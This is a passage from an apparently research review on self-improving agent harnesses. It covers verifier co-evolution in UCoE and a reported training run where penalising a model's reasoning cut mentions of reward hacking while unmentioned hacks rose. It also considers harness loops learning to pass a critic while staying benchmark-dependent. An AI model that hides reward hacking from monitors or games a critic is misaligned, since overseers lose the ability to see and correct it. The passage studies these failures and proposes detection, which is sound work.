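
The later edits differed from the earlier ones, so the stricter test does not show that the earlier gains were luck. The final test may also have been too weak to detect useful changes, because two of the benchmarks had only 19 and 42 validation tasks. *Veritas* held back separate test tasks, but its main results come from the tasks used in development and from two benchmarks that the researchers added later. The good results on the added benchmarks are for the whole system, most of which people designed, and do not isolate the effect of the loop's two principles. Running the harness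 with and without those principles on the held-back tasks would show what the loop contributed.

### Changing the check along with the harness

A fixed check also becomes less useful as the agent improves, because more of the agent's remaining mistakes are ones the check misses. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the verifier change during the run. Their method, UCoE, handles requests with no single right answer, such as writing a story. The verifier scores a draft on several criteria, suggests one repair and decides whether the repaired version is better. If it is, the harness may store the lesson for later tasks.

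Guo and colleagues had found that agents that rewrite their own tests can end up with tests that are too easy. UCoE guards against this with pairs of responses in which one is a damaged copy of the other, for example with required content removed. The better response is therefore known in advance. If $p_j$ is the share of pairs with damage of type $j$ on which a verifier picks the better response, its score is

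$$\frac{1}{4} \min_j \,(2p_j - 1)$$

The score depends only on the type of damage that the verifier handles worst, so good results on easy types can't make up for poor results on a hard one. A new verifier replaces the old one only if it improves this score, wins more pairs than it loses against the old one in a second set, and is not much worse on any type of damage.

In one update, the score rose from −0.0625 to the maximum of 0.25. On its worst type of pair, the old verifier had picked the better response 37.5% of the time, and the new one picked it every time. On separate pairs of ordinary responses, choosing with the new verifier raised the selection gain by 10.2 points, so the improvement extended beyond artificially damaged responses. But once a verifier has a perfect score, the pairs can no longer be used to identify a better one. Reusing the pairs at every update also turns them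 into training data for the verifier, which recreates the original problem at the verifier level.

The final judge was a larger model whose verdicts never reached the loop. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it preferred UCoE's responses to the unaided model's 58.3% of the time. With a fixed verifier the figure was 56.6%, and the 1.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. When UCoE updated the harness but did not repair the current response, the figure was 50.8%, barely above the 50% that would mean no improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising each answer, which takes extra computation on every task, rather than from a better harness.

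### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A loop could also learn to hide what its restraints forbid. No experiment described here tests this directly, but a related case comes from the training of model weights. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

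During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks increased from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

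A critic that rejects suspicious edits could have a similar effect on a harness loop. An edit written for one benchmark might pass the critic because it is worded generally, like the grading instructions that Meta-Harness added without naming a task. The number of rejected edits would then fall even if the harness was no less dependent on the benchmark.

The analogy is limited because the penalty changed the weights of Google's model, whereas a proposer's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only to rejections it reads about. A loop can still drift without any learning, because edits that the critic fails to recognize survive. The pressure is probably also weaker, since the critic in *RRSI* rejected only one of 38 coding candidates. A model's written reasoning can omit a shortcut it takes, but an edit must contain whatever changes the agent's behavior, so a reviewer can at least find the change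 in the code or the prompt. Google's figures also come from one small training run that was not part of any production model.

Researchers could test for the effect with a second reviewer whose verdicts never reach the loop. This reviewer would read accepted edits from early and late rounds without knowing which round each came from. If the critic rejected fewer edits over time but the second reviewer objected to as many late edits as early ones, the loop would have become better at passing the critic without becoming less dependent on the benchmark.
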